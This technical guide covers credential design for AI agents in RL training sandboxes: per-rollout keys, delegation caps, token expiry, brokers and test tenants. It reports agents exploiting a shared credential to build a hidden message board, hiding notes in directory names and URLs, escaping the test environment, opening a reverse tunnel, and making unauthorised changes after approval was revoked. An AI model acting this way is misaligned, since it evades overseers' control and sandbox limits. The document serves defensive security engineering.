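Each rollout should have its own key, role or account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that a service can't tell the intended agent from anything else that has the same static API key. If 1,000 rollouts share a key, the service's log shows them as a single client. Someone investigating a strange request then has to match timestamps against the training records, as the ROME team did with their firewall alerts.

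Sharing a key across rollouts also makes its caps ineffective. If 5,000 rollouts run each hour with two refunds each, a shared payments key would have to allow 10,000 refunds an hour, and one agent stuck in a loop could use them all. At $90 per refund, that would cost $900,000 on a live account, compared with $180 if the rollout had its own key.

A mock back end can easily give each rollout a separate identity. The key can be a random string that directs requests to that rollout's copy of the data. This is harder with a test tenant. Stripe's instructions for creating a restricted key involve its website and a two-factor check, which is hardly practical for a run that starts a new rollout every 0.7 seconds. Instead, the relay that enforces the caps can issue a key to each rollout and forward permitted requests under one Stripe key. The relay has to log which rollout made each request, because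 Stripe's log will show only the shared key.

The people and programs that build tasks also need identities separate from the agents'. Huang and colleagues keep environment builders and training agents on different accounts, and remove leftover build data before packaging an environment, so that reference answers don't reach the agent. Logs of recorded solutions need the same protection because they show which charge to refund.

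### OpenAI's shared package credential

In 2026, agents at OpenAI used a shared credential to communicate. OpenAI describes the case in its technical report on a security incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents in training and evaluation worked in isolated containers and installed software from an internal package service, which reduced their need for direct internet access. By design, many of these workloads shared a credential for this service. The agents needed it to fetch packages, but it also let them store files.

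On May 12, an agent in a training run got a task that required a protein database file it couldn't access. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and left a note on the package service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find notes like this one. Over time, the notes became a message board where agents posted requests and exchanged information. The shared credential already let them write to the package service, so they didn't need to exploit any vulnerability.

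The agent did not have the access it needed for the task, and its credential permitted more than it should have. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings more when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. The same pattern appeared in a cybersecurity evaluation of 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Impossible tasks are therefore a security problem as well as a waste of rollouts, and a credential scope that blocks every valid solution makes a task impossible.

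A message board also undermines the training signal, because an agent can score highly with an answer another agent found. GRPO would then reinforce asking for answers and do little to improve the skill the task was meant to teach.

On July 5 and 6, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads and restricted the kinds of request that agents could send to the package service. The messages continued, and by July 8 agents were leaving notes in directory names on the service. Later that month, agents escaped OpenAI's test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

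Separate identities would have made the notes easier to trace, but they don't stop communication if one rollout can read what another has written. Installing packages normally requires only reading, so a read-only credential would probably have prevented the first notes. If a task needs uploads, each rollout should have a private place for them. The builder should also check whether reading leaves traces that other rollouts can see. OpenAI describes agents hiding messages in web addresses that a shared index page stored, so even a list of recent requests can carry messages between agents.

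### Bounded delegation

A bug in a program that issues hundreds of thousands of credentials could give every rollout a payout key. Bounded delegation limits this risk by preventing any issuer from granting permissions it doesn't have.

DeepSeek's platform applies the rule through nested projects. Huang and colleagues explain that each project has policies for who may do what and quotas for resources such as computing power. An authorised person, program or agent can create a subproject, give it part of the parent's quota and grant permissions within it, but can't grant a permission they lack. A subproject can't exceed its parent's policies or quotas. If a research team has a quota of 10,000 sandboxes and gives a training job 4,000, the job can divide those 4,000 among its own subprojects but can't add to them.

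These projects govern the management of sandboxes, such as who may create or delete them. They don't determine whether an agent can issue a refund, but a builder can apply the same rule to task credentials. If the program that issues the payments keys has no authority over payouts, it can't give a rollout that authority by mistake. For a scope $S$ and a cap $c$, the rule is

$$S_{\text{child}} \subseteq S_{\text{parent}}, \qquad \sum c_{\text{child}} \le c_{\text{parent}}$$

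When an agent starts helper agents, a cap must limit their combined use. If a rollout with a cap of two refunds gave each of three helpers a copy of its key and a fresh count, the helpers could issue six refunds in total. The issuer must either divide the cap among the helpers or count all their refunds toward the rollout's single cap. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege* lists how to share such budgets along chains of agents as an open research question.

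Bounded delegation limits the permissions an agent can grant, but a helper without refund permission can still ask the agent that has it to issue the refund. This is known as the confused deputy problem, and Ji and colleagues list it as one of five routes to privilege escalation. The refund request then comes from an agent with a valid key and may be within every cap, so that agent has to judge whether the refund is justified.

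## Setting expiry, renewal and revocation

A credential's lifetime limits how long the agent, or anyone who steals the credential, can do what its scopes and caps allow. A refund rollout might take 15 minutes, but a payments key with no expiry date works until someone cancels it. Ideally each credential would stop working when its rollout ends, but how close a builder can get to that depends on how the service checks expiry.

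### Signed tokens and stored tokens

Some tokens contain their own expiry time. The usual format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), a digitally signed block of text that states whom the token identifies, what it permits and when it expires. A sample token in Google Cloud's *Token types* expires 300 seconds after it is issued. The service that receives the token checks the signature and compares the expiry time with its own clock. An agent can't extend its token by editing the time, because the signature would no longer match.

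A service that checks only a token's signature and expiry time cannot cancel a single token early. Replacing the signing key would invalidate every other token signed with it. The service could instead keep a list of cancelled tokens, but it would have to check the list at every request, which loses much of the convenience of signing.

A token can instead be a random string that the service looks up in a table of scopes and expiry times. Deleting a token's row cancels it. But every request then needs a lookup, and nobody can log in when the table is unavailable.

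In April 2026, GitHub (2026) began replacing stored tokens with signed ones for GitHub Apps, which are programs that act on an organisation's repositories. It wanted to issue tokens faster under heavy load. The old tokens were 40 characters long and the new ones are about 520, so a filter that removes secrets from training records by looking for the old pattern can miss the new tokens. A follow-up notice from GitHub (2026) gives a search pattern that matches both.

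A builder can't tell from a token's appearance whether it can be revoked. Google Cloud's access tokens for service accounts, which are accounts for programs, look like random strings but can't be revoked. GitHub is converting its installation tokens to the signed format, yet its documentation still includes an API request for revoking a single one. The builder should test this before a run by revoking a token and then trying to use it.

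### Provider limits

The table shows the limits that AWS, Google Cloud and GitHub publish for credentials that a builder might give an agent.

| Credential | Minimum | Default | Maximum | Can the builder cancel one early? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS assumed role | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 1 to 12 hours, set on the role | Yes, with a policy that denies the session |
| AWS federation token for an IAM user | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 36 hours | Yes, with a similar policy |
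| Google Cloud service account token | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour, or 12 if the organisation allows it | No |
| GitHub App installation token | Fixed | 1 hour | Fixed | Yes |
| GitHub App user token | No published minimum | 8 hours | None, if the app's owner turns expiry off | Yes |

The AWS maximum has an exception. A training program on AWS often uses a role it already holds to take on a second role for each rollout. AWS's *API Operations* calls this role chaining and states that the resulting credentials can last at most one hour, whatever maximum the second role has. If the program asks for three hours, the request fails and the rollout gets no credential.

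Temporary AWS credentials stay valid until they expire, but AWS checks the permissions behind them at every request. According to *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*, an administrator can therefore block one session by name, so it helps to name each session after its rollout. The change can take a few minutes to take effect, which is a large part of a 15-minute rollout. An administrator can also revoke a role's active sessions with a button, but *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that this affects everyone using the role. If all the refund rollouts shared one role, using the button would stop every rollout in progress.

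GitHub has a different limit for OAuth apps, an older kind of integration. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, each combination of user, app and scope can have ten tokens, and creating more revokes the oldest. If an app requests more than ten in an hour, the user must respond to a confirmation page in their browser, and no one will be there to do so during training. The 16 rollouts in a group therefore can't each have their own token for the same combination. Installation tokens suit training better, since the builder can restrict each one to particular repositories and permissions.

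### Databases and open sessions

Database logins often come with a lease. Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing and issuing secrets, can create a temporary database role when a rollout starts. HashiCorp's *Manage dynamic leases* explains that the login lasts as long as its lease, which the holder can renew up to a maximum. In an example from IBM, Vault creates a read-only PostgreSQL role with a lease of one hour by default and 24 hours at most, and sets the role's password to expire with the lease.

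A PostgreSQL password's expiry date doesn't end a session that is already open. PostgreSQL checks the password when a program connects, so an agent that connects in its first minute can keep running queries after the password expires. According to PostgreSQL's *CREATE ROLE*, the expiry date applies to the password, not the role, and has no effect on logins that don't use a password. AWS's database login tokens expire after 15 minutes, but AWS says this doesn't affect sessions that are already open.

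The same expiry can therefore leave access open too long or cut it off too soon, depending on how the agent's tools connect. If the database tool keeps one connection open, the agent retains access after the deadline, but if the tool opens a new connection for each query, the agent loses access in the middle of its work.

Cancelling the login may not close the connection either. In *When watching a lease, it's not getting revoked*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, a Vault user reported that PostgreSQL connections stayed open after revocation. The user fixed this by adding a command that terminates every connection belonging to the role. Destroying the sandbox will usually close the agent's own connections, but not one that an outsider opened with a leaked password.

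Revocation can also fail. According to HashiCorp's *How to list and revoke Vault irrevocable leases by Vault lease id*, Vault typically stops trying after six attempts and marks the lease as irrevocable, often because it can't reach the database. The password's expiry date is a useful backup in that case, since PostgreSQL enforces it independently of Vault. After a run, the builder should list the irrevocable leases and remove their leftover database roles.

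### Choosing a lifetime

The average number of live credentials in a steady run is the rate at which the system issues them multiplied by how long each one works:

$$\text{live tokens} = \text{rollouts per hour} \times \text{hours each token works}$$

A system that starts 5,000 rollouts an hour and gives each one a one-hour token has about 5,000 live tokens at any time. If rollouts average 15 minutes, most of those tokens belong to rollouts that have already finished. Revoking each token when its rollout ends reduces the number to 1,250. Twelve-hour tokens without revocation would raise it to 60,000.

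With revocation in place, a token's lifetime matters only if the system fails to cancel it. Suppose tokens last three hours and revocation fails for 1% of rollouts, or 50 an hour. Each of those tokens works for about 2.75 hours longer than it should, which adds about 138 live tokens to the 1,250. Three-hour tokens with slightly unreliable revocation therefore leave far fewer live tokens than one-hour tokens with no revocation.

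Each live token is still a risk, even when there are fewer of them. A program that steals a refund key can use it within a second, so even a five-minute lifetime won't prevent a financial loss. The cap on refunds limits that loss.

The lifetime must be long enough for slow rollouts, so the builder should look at the longest durations and not just the average. Write $D$ for the time from issuing a token to its last necessary use, and $\varepsilon$ for the share of rollouts that the builder is willing to break. The lifetime $L$ should then satisfy

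$$P(D > L) \le \varepsilon$$

This time includes any wait for a sandbox after the system issues the token, and the scoring stage if the checker uses the same credential. Suppose rollouts in a pilot of the refund task take 15 minutes on average, with 98.5% finishing within an hour and 99.9% within three hours. One-hour tokens would expire during 1.5% of the run's rollouts, or 4,800, and three-hour tokens would expire during about 320.

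The typical duration of a sandbox can be a poor guide to how long the slowest ones last. Most of DeepSeek's containers finish well within an hour, but the slowest 1% last more than three hours. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern in microVMs (lightweight virtual machines), with a median of 15.5 minutes. If the refund run had the same distribution as DeepSeek's containers and each token had to last as long as its sandbox, three-hour tokens would break more than 3,200 rollouts.

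The pilot must be large enough to include some of these slow cases. By the rule of three, even if 3,000 pilot rollouts all finish within the lifetime, that is still consistent with a true breakage rate of 0.1%. Training can also change rollout durations, for example if the agent learns to check its work more thoroughly.

A firmer approach is to put a time limit on the rollout and make the token last several minutes longer than that limit. A slow agent's rollout then ends before its token expires, and the builder can state the limit in the task's instructions. If the token expired first, the agent could get an unexplained 401 error while issuing a refund, which might send it looking for another credential. As the previous section described, OpenAI's agents probed their surroundings more when expected access was missing.

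### How expiry distorts training

A breakage rate of 1.5% sounds small, but GRPO compares each rollout with the other 15 attempts at the same task. If expiry breaks rollouts independently, the chance that a group contains at least one broken rollout is

$$1 - (1 - 0.015)^{16} \approx 0.21$$

About 21% of the groups, or some 4,300 of the 20,000 refund tasks, would contain a score that expiry may have changed.

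Consider a group with 8 true successes. The mean score is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1. If a token expires just before one successful agent closes its ticket, the checker records 7 successes. The mean falls to 0.4375 and the standard deviation to about 0.496, which gives the interrupted rollout an advantage of

$$A = \frac{0 - 0.4375}{0.496} \approx -0.88$$

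The update now discourages a correct solution almost as strongly as it would have encouraged it. The scores of the seven remaining successes also rise from +1 to about +1.13, and those of the eight real failures rise from −1 to −0.88.

Credential expiry can harm training more on hard tasks. When only one attempt in 16 succeeds, that success has an advantage of about +3.87. If expiry turns it into a failure, all 16 scores are 0 and the group provides no training signal.

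Expiry also affects rollouts unevenly, because only long ones outlast the credential. A refund agent that reads the company's policy and compares the shipping records is more likely to run out of time than one that refunds the first plausible charge. Over thousands of updates, this favours hasty agents. A builder who looked only at the average score might see a small loss of accuracy and miss the change in behaviour.

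Long rollouts also tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so the 21% figure may overstate how many groups are affected and understate the damage in each. If the 4,800 broken rollouts were concentrated at 8 per group, they would affect only 600 groups, but half of the attempts in each would have unreliable scores.

### Renewing, discarding or extending

The builder can renew tokens during long rollouts, discard the rollouts that expiry interrupts, or issue longer-lived tokens from the start.

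Longer-lived tokens are the simplest remedy when the provider allows them and the system can revoke them. They work well for AWS roles that don't involve chaining, but less well for Google Cloud's service account tokens, because a 12-hour token that can't be revoked stays valid for more than 11 hours after a typical rollout ends. A leaked key to a mock back end is useless, so the builder can let such keys outlast any rollout unless the task is meant to teach the agent to handle expiry.

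Renewal suits services that allow only short token lifetimes, but it should happen outside the sandbox. An agent that can renew its own token has long-term access, however short each token's lifetime is. Standard tools can make this mistake easy. GitHub's software kit uses the app's signing key to request a new installation token whenever the old one expires, so installing the kit in the sandbox would put that key within the agent's reach. GitHub's user tokens come with a refresh token that can be used to get new ones, and the builder should keep that outside the sandbox too.

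Google Cloud separates the two roles more clearly. When one service account creates a token for another, it doesn't get a refresh token. According to Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for a service account*, the first account has to repeat the original request to get a new access token. A broker outside the sandbox can hold the first account and renew the second account's tokens, as the next section explains.

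Each renewal must repeat the original restrictions. If a request for a GitHub installation token doesn't list repositories and permissions, the token gets all of those the app has. If a renewal program omits the list, then after the first hour a tightly restricted agent would have access to every repository the app can reach. AWS has a similar problem. A program can narrow a role for one session by attaching a policy to the request, but the next session is as broad as the role unless the program attaches the policy again. Any count of refunds must also carry over, or each new token would allow two more refunds.

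Discarding interrupted rollouts keeps false failures out of the update. In the group with 8 true successes, dropping the interrupted one leaves 7 successes among 15 attempts, and each success has an advantage of about +1.07. The update then neither discourages the interrupted solution nor teaches the agent to repeat it. If the system always discards the slowest attempts, the agent learns mainly from quick ones.

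Discarding interrupted rollouts also wastes more computing time than their number implies. The refund run uses about 80,000 sandbox-hours at 15 minutes per rollout. The 4,800 interrupted rollouts are only about 1.5% of the total, but each runs for at least an hour, so together they use at least 6% of those hours. Discarding them also gives the agent a reason to stall after a mistake, because a failed rollout normally gets a negative advantage, while one still running when the token expires gets none.

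Most runs on a real service work best with a time limit on the rollout, a token that outlasts that limit, and revocation when the rollout ends. If the provider's maximum token lifetime is shorter than the time limit, an outside program should renew the token. The system should discard a rollout only when the infrastructure has failed, and should record how often it discards rollouts and how long they had run.

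### Paused and replayed rollouts

Training jobs can stop for hours at a time. When a DeepSeek job loses its processors, the training program signals the platform to pause all of the job's sandboxes. The platform freezes a container's running programs and moves much of their memory to disk. It saves a microVM's memory in a snapshot and shuts the machine down. The next request to a paused sandbox resumes it automatically.

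A token can expire while its sandbox is paused. If the system issues a one-hour token at 2:00, pauses the rollout at 2:10 and resumes it at 5:10, the token will have expired more than two hours earlier. Every other rollout paused at the same time has the same problem. In the refund run, about 1,250 rollouts would fail together, enough to fill 78 groups. If some members of a group had finished before the pause, GRPO would compare their real scores with failures caused by expired tokens.

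The system should therefore revoke tokens when it pauses a job and issue new ones before any agent resumes. On a platform like DeepSeek's, where any request can wake a sandbox, the agent's next command may wake it and run with the old token. Tools with open database connections may also have to log in again.

A snapshot taken during a rollout contains whatever secrets were in memory, so it needs the same protection as those secrets until they expire. DeepSeek's platform can also start new sandboxes from a saved one. If a builder saves a sandbox after logging in, every rollout that starts from that copy may share the same credential. The system should add credentials to a sandbox only after restoring it.

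Resuming can also repeat actions. DeepSeek's earlier system needed its command log and recorded results because the agent's program ran on the same processors as the training job. When the job lost those processors, the program disappeared but the sandbox survived. From DeepSeek-V4.1 onward, the agent's program runs outside the interruptible processors, so a training job can reconnect to a rollout that still has its full state, without a replay.

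Recorded results leave a small gap in which a replay can repeat a command. If the system crashes after the payments service pays a refund the agent requested, but before recording the reply, the log has no result for that command, so a replay requests the refund again. Payments services commonly prevent this with an idempotency key, a unique label attached to a request. If the service receives a second request with the same label, it returns the first result and doesn't pay again.

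The program that relays the agent's calls should create the label from the rollout and the position of the call, such as "rollout 48213, call 7", and save it before sending the request. It shouldn't use the token, because the token may change during a pause. The label should block only the repeats that the infrastructure causes. If it used only the customer and the amount, it would also block a second refund that the agent issues by mistake, and that call should reach the service so that the checker can penalise it. Services usually store labels for a limited time, so after a very long pause the system should check whether the refund exists before sending the request again.

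### Permanent effects of temporary permission

Expiring or revoking a credential doesn't undo what the agent did with it. If the agent refunds the wrong customer in minute 14 and the system revokes its key in minute 15, the money is still gone. The agent can also keep what it has read, and the text stays in the training records.

An agent may use a temporary credential to create a permanent one. If a 15-minute token lets the agent add users, create API keys or schedule jobs that run later under another account, the agent can have access for years. Short-lived credentials should therefore exclude these actions as strictly as long-lived ones, unless the task requires them on a mock system.

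Permission can also end after an agent checks it but before the service acts. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an approval, prepares a software release and publishes it after the owner has withdrawn the approval. The software hasn't changed, so a service that checks only its version accepts the release.

Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service check permission in the same indivisible step that makes the change. If a separate service handles approvals, it issues a single-use permission that covers one exact action and expires if unused. The service making the change consumes that permission as it writes. In a test with coding agents running on two Anthropic models and one OpenAI model, an ordinary publishing service carried out all 12 releases whose approval the owner had revoked, while a service with the combined check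 carried out none. In 11 of 12 cases where the service refused and the agent had received no notice, the agent published to a test site instead, which its instructions allowed.

The agents were much less reliable at noticing for themselves that permission had been withdrawn. In a separate study, five models were given the rule about approvals in their instructions. Without a notice, all five usually completed their tasks by making unauthorised changes, even when they could have looked up the current status. Timely notices prevented nearly all such changes by three of the models but fewer by the other two. In the refund task, the payments service or the relay in front of it should therefore check the token and the remaining refund count at the moment it issues the refund. This check would not stop an agent with a valid token and an unused refund from paying the wrong customer, and the payment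 could not be reversed.

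## Keeping real keys outside the sandbox

An expiry date limits how long a stolen key works, but an agent that never holds the key can't leak it. A credential broker is a service outside the sandbox that holds real secrets and adds them to permitted requests. The agent sees only a placeholder key, a string that grants no access, and the broker replaces it with the real key before forwarding the request.

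### Where a key can end up

Suppose the builder of the refund task puts a real payments key in the sandbox. The usual place is an environment variable, a named value that programs in the sandbox can read. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can access any files and credentials in its environment. Keeping the key in a secrets manager doesn't help if the manager then copies it into the sandbox.

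Developers also leave keys in configuration files. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, GitGuardian, which sells secret-detection software, counted 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, 2,117 of which still worked. Popular setup guides often tell developers to put keys there.

A program can leak a key by printing it. Agent frameworks copy a program's output into the model's context, which is the model's input for its next action, so a forgotten debugging line can expose the key to the model. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills (packages of instructions and code that extend an agent) and found that 520 leaked credentials. Debug output accounted for 73.5% of the accidental flaws.

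A key in the context also ends up in the stored transcript. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) covers 230,935 saved sessions with a security agent, in which 112 users pasted OpenAI project keys into their prompts. Some transcripts later become public. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) identified 34 different API keys, some still in use, in a collection of coding conversations.

Removing keys from the visible text of a session may not protect them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) studied 6,708 agent sessions posted online with the model's reasoning in encrypted form. The researchers could read this reasoning, and in 4.9% of the sessions it contained at least one real sensitive item. Sessions from genuine users yielded 62 API keys and 33 passwords. A common cause was a request to clean up the session, which led the model to list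 in its reasoning the values it had to remove.

Agents can also publish keys. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings resembling API keys in public posts by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though these may not be real keys.

Owners often fail to cancel leaked keys. GitGuardian found 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025. About 1.28 million of these were for AI services, 81% more than a year earlier. When the company retested credentials that had worked in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

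### What a model can memorise

Training can also store a key in the model's weights. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, fine-tuned three open models on code containing API keys from five providers, then asked them to complete similar code. Taking each model's most likely answer recovered an average of 28% to 44% of the keys. Three deployed models also produced keys that the researchers found on public GitHub pages, but the researchers didn't test whether those keys worked.

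The controlled experiment used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce its training text. There is less evidence on reinforcement learning. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) reported limited research and cited earlier work that found minimal memorisation of reinforcement learning data.

Newer results are less reassuring. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) tracked false statements that models wrote while reasoning toward correct answers. After training rewarded those answers, recall of the false statements rose by an average of 4.83 points, compared with 0.17 for similar statements that received no reward. Models remembered a statement almost as well when they had immediately retracted it. GRPO could similarly strengthen a model's recall of a key that the agent types during a successful rollout.

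Keys in the task's instructions may also be at risk, because the model could memorise them during training. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems could reproduce some of its training questions word for word. They couldn't explain why, since the training objective doesn't directly reward repeating a question.

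None of these reinforcement learning experiments used API keys, so the danger to a payments key is an inference. The danger would be greatest if every rollout shared one key. With a 25% success rate, 80,000 successful refund rollouts could contain that key. If each rollout had its own key, the model would have far fewer chances to memorise any one of them, and each key should have expired before anyone could extract it.

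Keeping secrets out of reinforcement learning tasks doesn't protect those the model memorised earlier. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, trained models on harmless factual questions and then asked them for 200 real email addresses. The share that DeepSeek-V3.1 revealed rose from 15.5% to 37.0%. Developers who reuse successful rollouts for supervised fine-tuning should therefore remove any keys from them first.

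### How a broker handles a request

With a broker, a refund takes the following path:

1. The agent writes an ordinary payments request with the placeholder where the key belongs. The sandbox's network rules send all outgoing traffic to the broker.
2. The broker identifies the rollout from its network connection or from a signed token issued by the training platform. It ignores any rollout number the agent writes, because the agent could write another rollout's number.
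3. The broker checks the destination and the action against that rollout's scope and remaining refunds.
4. If the request passes, the broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
5. The payments service replies. The broker removes any secrets from the reply and returns the rest to the agent.
6. The broker records the rollout, the action and the outcome, but leaves the key out of the log.

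HTTPS encrypts requests, so the broker must decrypt a request before it can check the action. To do this, it accepts the sandbox's encrypted connection itself, inspects the request and opens a second connection to the service. Programs in the sandbox must therefore trust the broker's certificate. Anthropic warns that if a proxy checks only the hostname supplied by the client, code in the sandbox may be able to reach hosts outside the approved list.

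The broker must also be configured with the exact place in a request where the key belongs. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes an experimental option that replaces the placeholder anywhere in a request to an approved host, which helps with services that take the key in the request body. But if the refund agent quoted its ticket placeholder in a reply to the customer, a broker using this option would put the real token in the ticket. Replacing the placeholder only in the field that the service uses for authentication avoids this.

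Replies can also expose real credentials, because a service may repeat a request's headers in an error message or issue a new token. Docker masks tokens in login replies by default, but a setting can let the real token through. A filter that searches for the exact key can miss an encoded copy.

### The version in OpenAI's documentation

OpenAI offers a broker for sandboxes it hosts. A developer stores a GitHub token in a vault and attaches the vault to a session. The sandbox receives a placeholder in the environment variable GITHUB_TOKEN, so the agent sees only the placeholder if it prints the variable. A proxy inserts the real token when the agent sends a request to an approved host.

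The developer writes two lists, one of hosts the sandbox can reach and another of hosts that can receive the secret. An agent can then read a documentation site without sending it the GitHub token. Neither list limits what the agent can do on those hosts, so if the token permits deleting a repository, the agent can still delete it through the proxy. To prevent this, the developer has to narrow the token's permissions or add a relay that enforces scopes and caps.

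Replacing a secret in OpenAI's vault affects only new sessions, so a training system can't renew a one-hour token this way during a longer rollout. When a rollout ends, the system must revoke the token at GitHub and stop any running session, because deleting the stored copy does neither.

Docker's broker can immediately update a secret for a single running sandbox. It can also fetch secrets from another program, but by default it reuses each one for 55 minutes. If the tokens last 15 minutes, the builder must shorten that period or the broker will send expired ones.

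Anthropic also recommends a proxy outside the agent's environment. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment that runs a broker in a separate container beside each agent. An audit had found keys in shell settings, configuration files and workspace files. Someone who takes over an agent can now send requests through the broker but can't copy the keys.

### A September 2026 test

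*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one such design, Corvic Security Vault, hides its secrets. All the paper's authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault. Code in the sandbox names a connection to a service, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that service's host.

The researchers ran two experiments on September 27, one with a connection to GitHub and the other to FRED, an economic data service. They set the expected result of each probe in advance. One probe checked that an authenticated GitHub request succeeded, since otherwise a sandbox with no network access would have looked secure. Other probes searched environment variables and 12 common locations for credential files. The researchers also called three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, to see whether the vault would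 send them the secret.

All 16 probes gave the expected result. The GitHub request succeeded even though the code in the sandbox had no credential, and none of the three websites received a credential. The sandbox also couldn't reach two cloud metadata addresses, where programs on a cloud machine can often get credentials.

The FRED connection failed, however. The service rejected the request because the vault put the key in a header instead of the web address, where FRED expects it. The researchers scored this failure separately from the 16 security probes because no secret had leaked. In training, the same mistake would give a correct agent a score of 0, so builders should test every connection before a run.

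Kenney and colleagues tested the vault with a fixed list of sixteen hand-picked probes, which can't establish how often it would fail. They didn't test redirects, renewal of login tokens or a compromised destination, and an agent in training could try many more approaches over 320,000 rollouts. The study is good evidence that the basic design works in the tested configuration, but independent testers still need to try to break it.

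### What a broker can't prevent

An agent can misuse a key without seeing it. If the refund agent asks the broker to pay the wrong customer and the request is within its caps, the broker will add the key and send it. Kenney and colleagues scored several threats out of 25, based on likelihood and impact. They judged that the vault reduced the score for a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4, but reduced the score for a connection with too many permissions only from 20 to 15.

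Outsiders may also be able to use the broker. If an agent opens a reverse tunnel, as ROME's agent did, someone on the other end could send the broker requests through the sandbox. Their access should end when the system destroys the sandbox, unlike access through a stolen bearer token.

The broker is a valuable target because it holds keys for many rollouts. Kenney and colleagues cite a 2024 incident in which Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that users had stored for Spaces, its application-hosting service. Builders can limit the damage from a breach by giving each training run its own broker and storing only test-tenant keys in it.

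The destination service can also enforce the limits. Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) describes a gateway that checks an agent's identity token, works out its permissions and requests temporary AWS credentials limited to those permissions. AWS then enforces the limits on every request. The gateway keeps the master credentials, but the agent receives the temporary ones, which last 15 minutes in Red Hat's demonstration.

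A broker protects only the secrets stored in it. When developers run the sandbox themselves, OpenAI's design leaves one key readable inside the sandbox, although that key can only connect environments to OpenAI. A training sandbox may also contain credentials for the platform's own services, such as the shared package credential that OpenAI's agents used to exchange messages. Builders should check for such credentials even when the task uses a mock back end.

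### What a broker costs a training task

Placeholders work well for keys in web requests and less well for other kinds of login.

| Login method | Does a simple placeholder work? | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Key in an HTTPS header | Yes | None needed |
| Key in a web address or request body | Only if the broker supports it | A rule written for that service |
| Signed request | No | A tool outside the sandbox, or temporary credentials |
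| Database password | Usually not | A temporary login with few permissions |
| SSH key | No | A signing program outside the sandbox |

OpenAI's proxy replaces placeholders only in HTTPS headers and on two network ports. This doesn't work when a program has to use the secret in a calculation. AWS, for example, requires clients to sign most requests with a secret key, and a signature made with a placeholder would be invalid. OpenAI suggests keeping the credential in the developer's application and giving the agent a tool that performs the operation. The agent then gets no practice building signed requests, which matters if the task is meant to teach that skill.

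For SSH, a common way to log in to remote machines, Docker passes signing requests to a program outside the sandbox. The agent can get signatures but can't copy the private key. For databases, Red Hat suggests temporary users with restricted permissions. This approach suits the refund agent. Its database role can only read invented records, so a leaked password would expose little.

Some programs check a key's format when they start and reject a placeholder that doesn't match. A placeholder in the right format solves this, but a scanner that searches transcripts for leaked keys may then flag it in every rollout. The builder should give the scanner a list of placeholders to ignore.

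The added delay is usually minor. If the broker adds 50 milliseconds to each of ten calls, a refund rollout takes half a second longer. Over 320,000 rollouts, that adds about 44 sandbox-hours to a run that uses 80,000, or less than 0.1%. A broker outage would be much worse, since every rollout in progress could fail at once.

A broker also prevents the agent from practising with real secrets. Printing a placeholder does no harm, so the agent has no reason to avoid it unless the checker penalises it. But the agent may later work somewhere without a broker. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol servers, 53% of which relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. A task that teaches an agent to replace a leaked password needs a secret that the agent can read and mishandle. The builder can use a fake password that only a simulation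 accepts, and have the checker fail any rollout that prints it.

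## Running test tenants on real services

A broker can hide a test tenant's key from the agent, but the agent's actions with that key still run on the provider's servers. The builder has to find out how isolated the tenant is, keep enough tenants ready, and reset each one to a known state before another rollout uses it.

### What a tenant shares with the live product

A good test tenant has its own data, users, keys and bill. Stripe calls its test tenants sandboxes, but they aren't the containers that agents run in. According to Stripe's *Testing use cases*, test and live keys can't reach each other's customers or charges, and test payments don't reach banks or card networks. Each sandbox has its own settings, and administrators can invite people to it without giving them access to the live account.

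Stripe's older test mode shares some settings with the live business, so an agent that changes one of them on the test website may also change it for real customers. An agent that works through the website should use one of Stripe's newer test tenants, which are more separate from the live business.

Even a well-separated tenant usually runs the same software as the live product. If the provider updates that software during a 64-hour run, later rollouts may get different responses from earlier ones. Test and live use can also share a rate limit. GitHub allows an authenticated personal account 5,000 requests an hour (Choubey, 2026, *GitHub MCP server*). A training run that borrows an employee's account can therefore use up the allowance for that person's other tools.

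The tenant may also share outgoing mail and login systems with production. If the agent logs in to the tenant through the company's single sign-on, the same login might give it access to the company's payroll system or source code. The agent's account should exist only inside the tenant.

### Four kinds of tenant compared

| Tenant | Lifetime | Quotas | Differences from the live product |
|---|---|---|---|
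| Stripe test tenant | Until someone deletes it; 7 or 60 days for two temporary kinds | Five per account; 25 requests a second, against 100 live | No real payments or identity checks; simpler disputes; different response times |
| Salesforce scratch org | 1 to 30 days, 7 by default | 3 to 100 at once and 6 to 200 new ones a day, depending on edition | 500 MB of data and 50 MB of files; none of the company's own records |
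| Separate cloud account | Until someone closes it | Set by the provider for each service | None: machines and charges are real |
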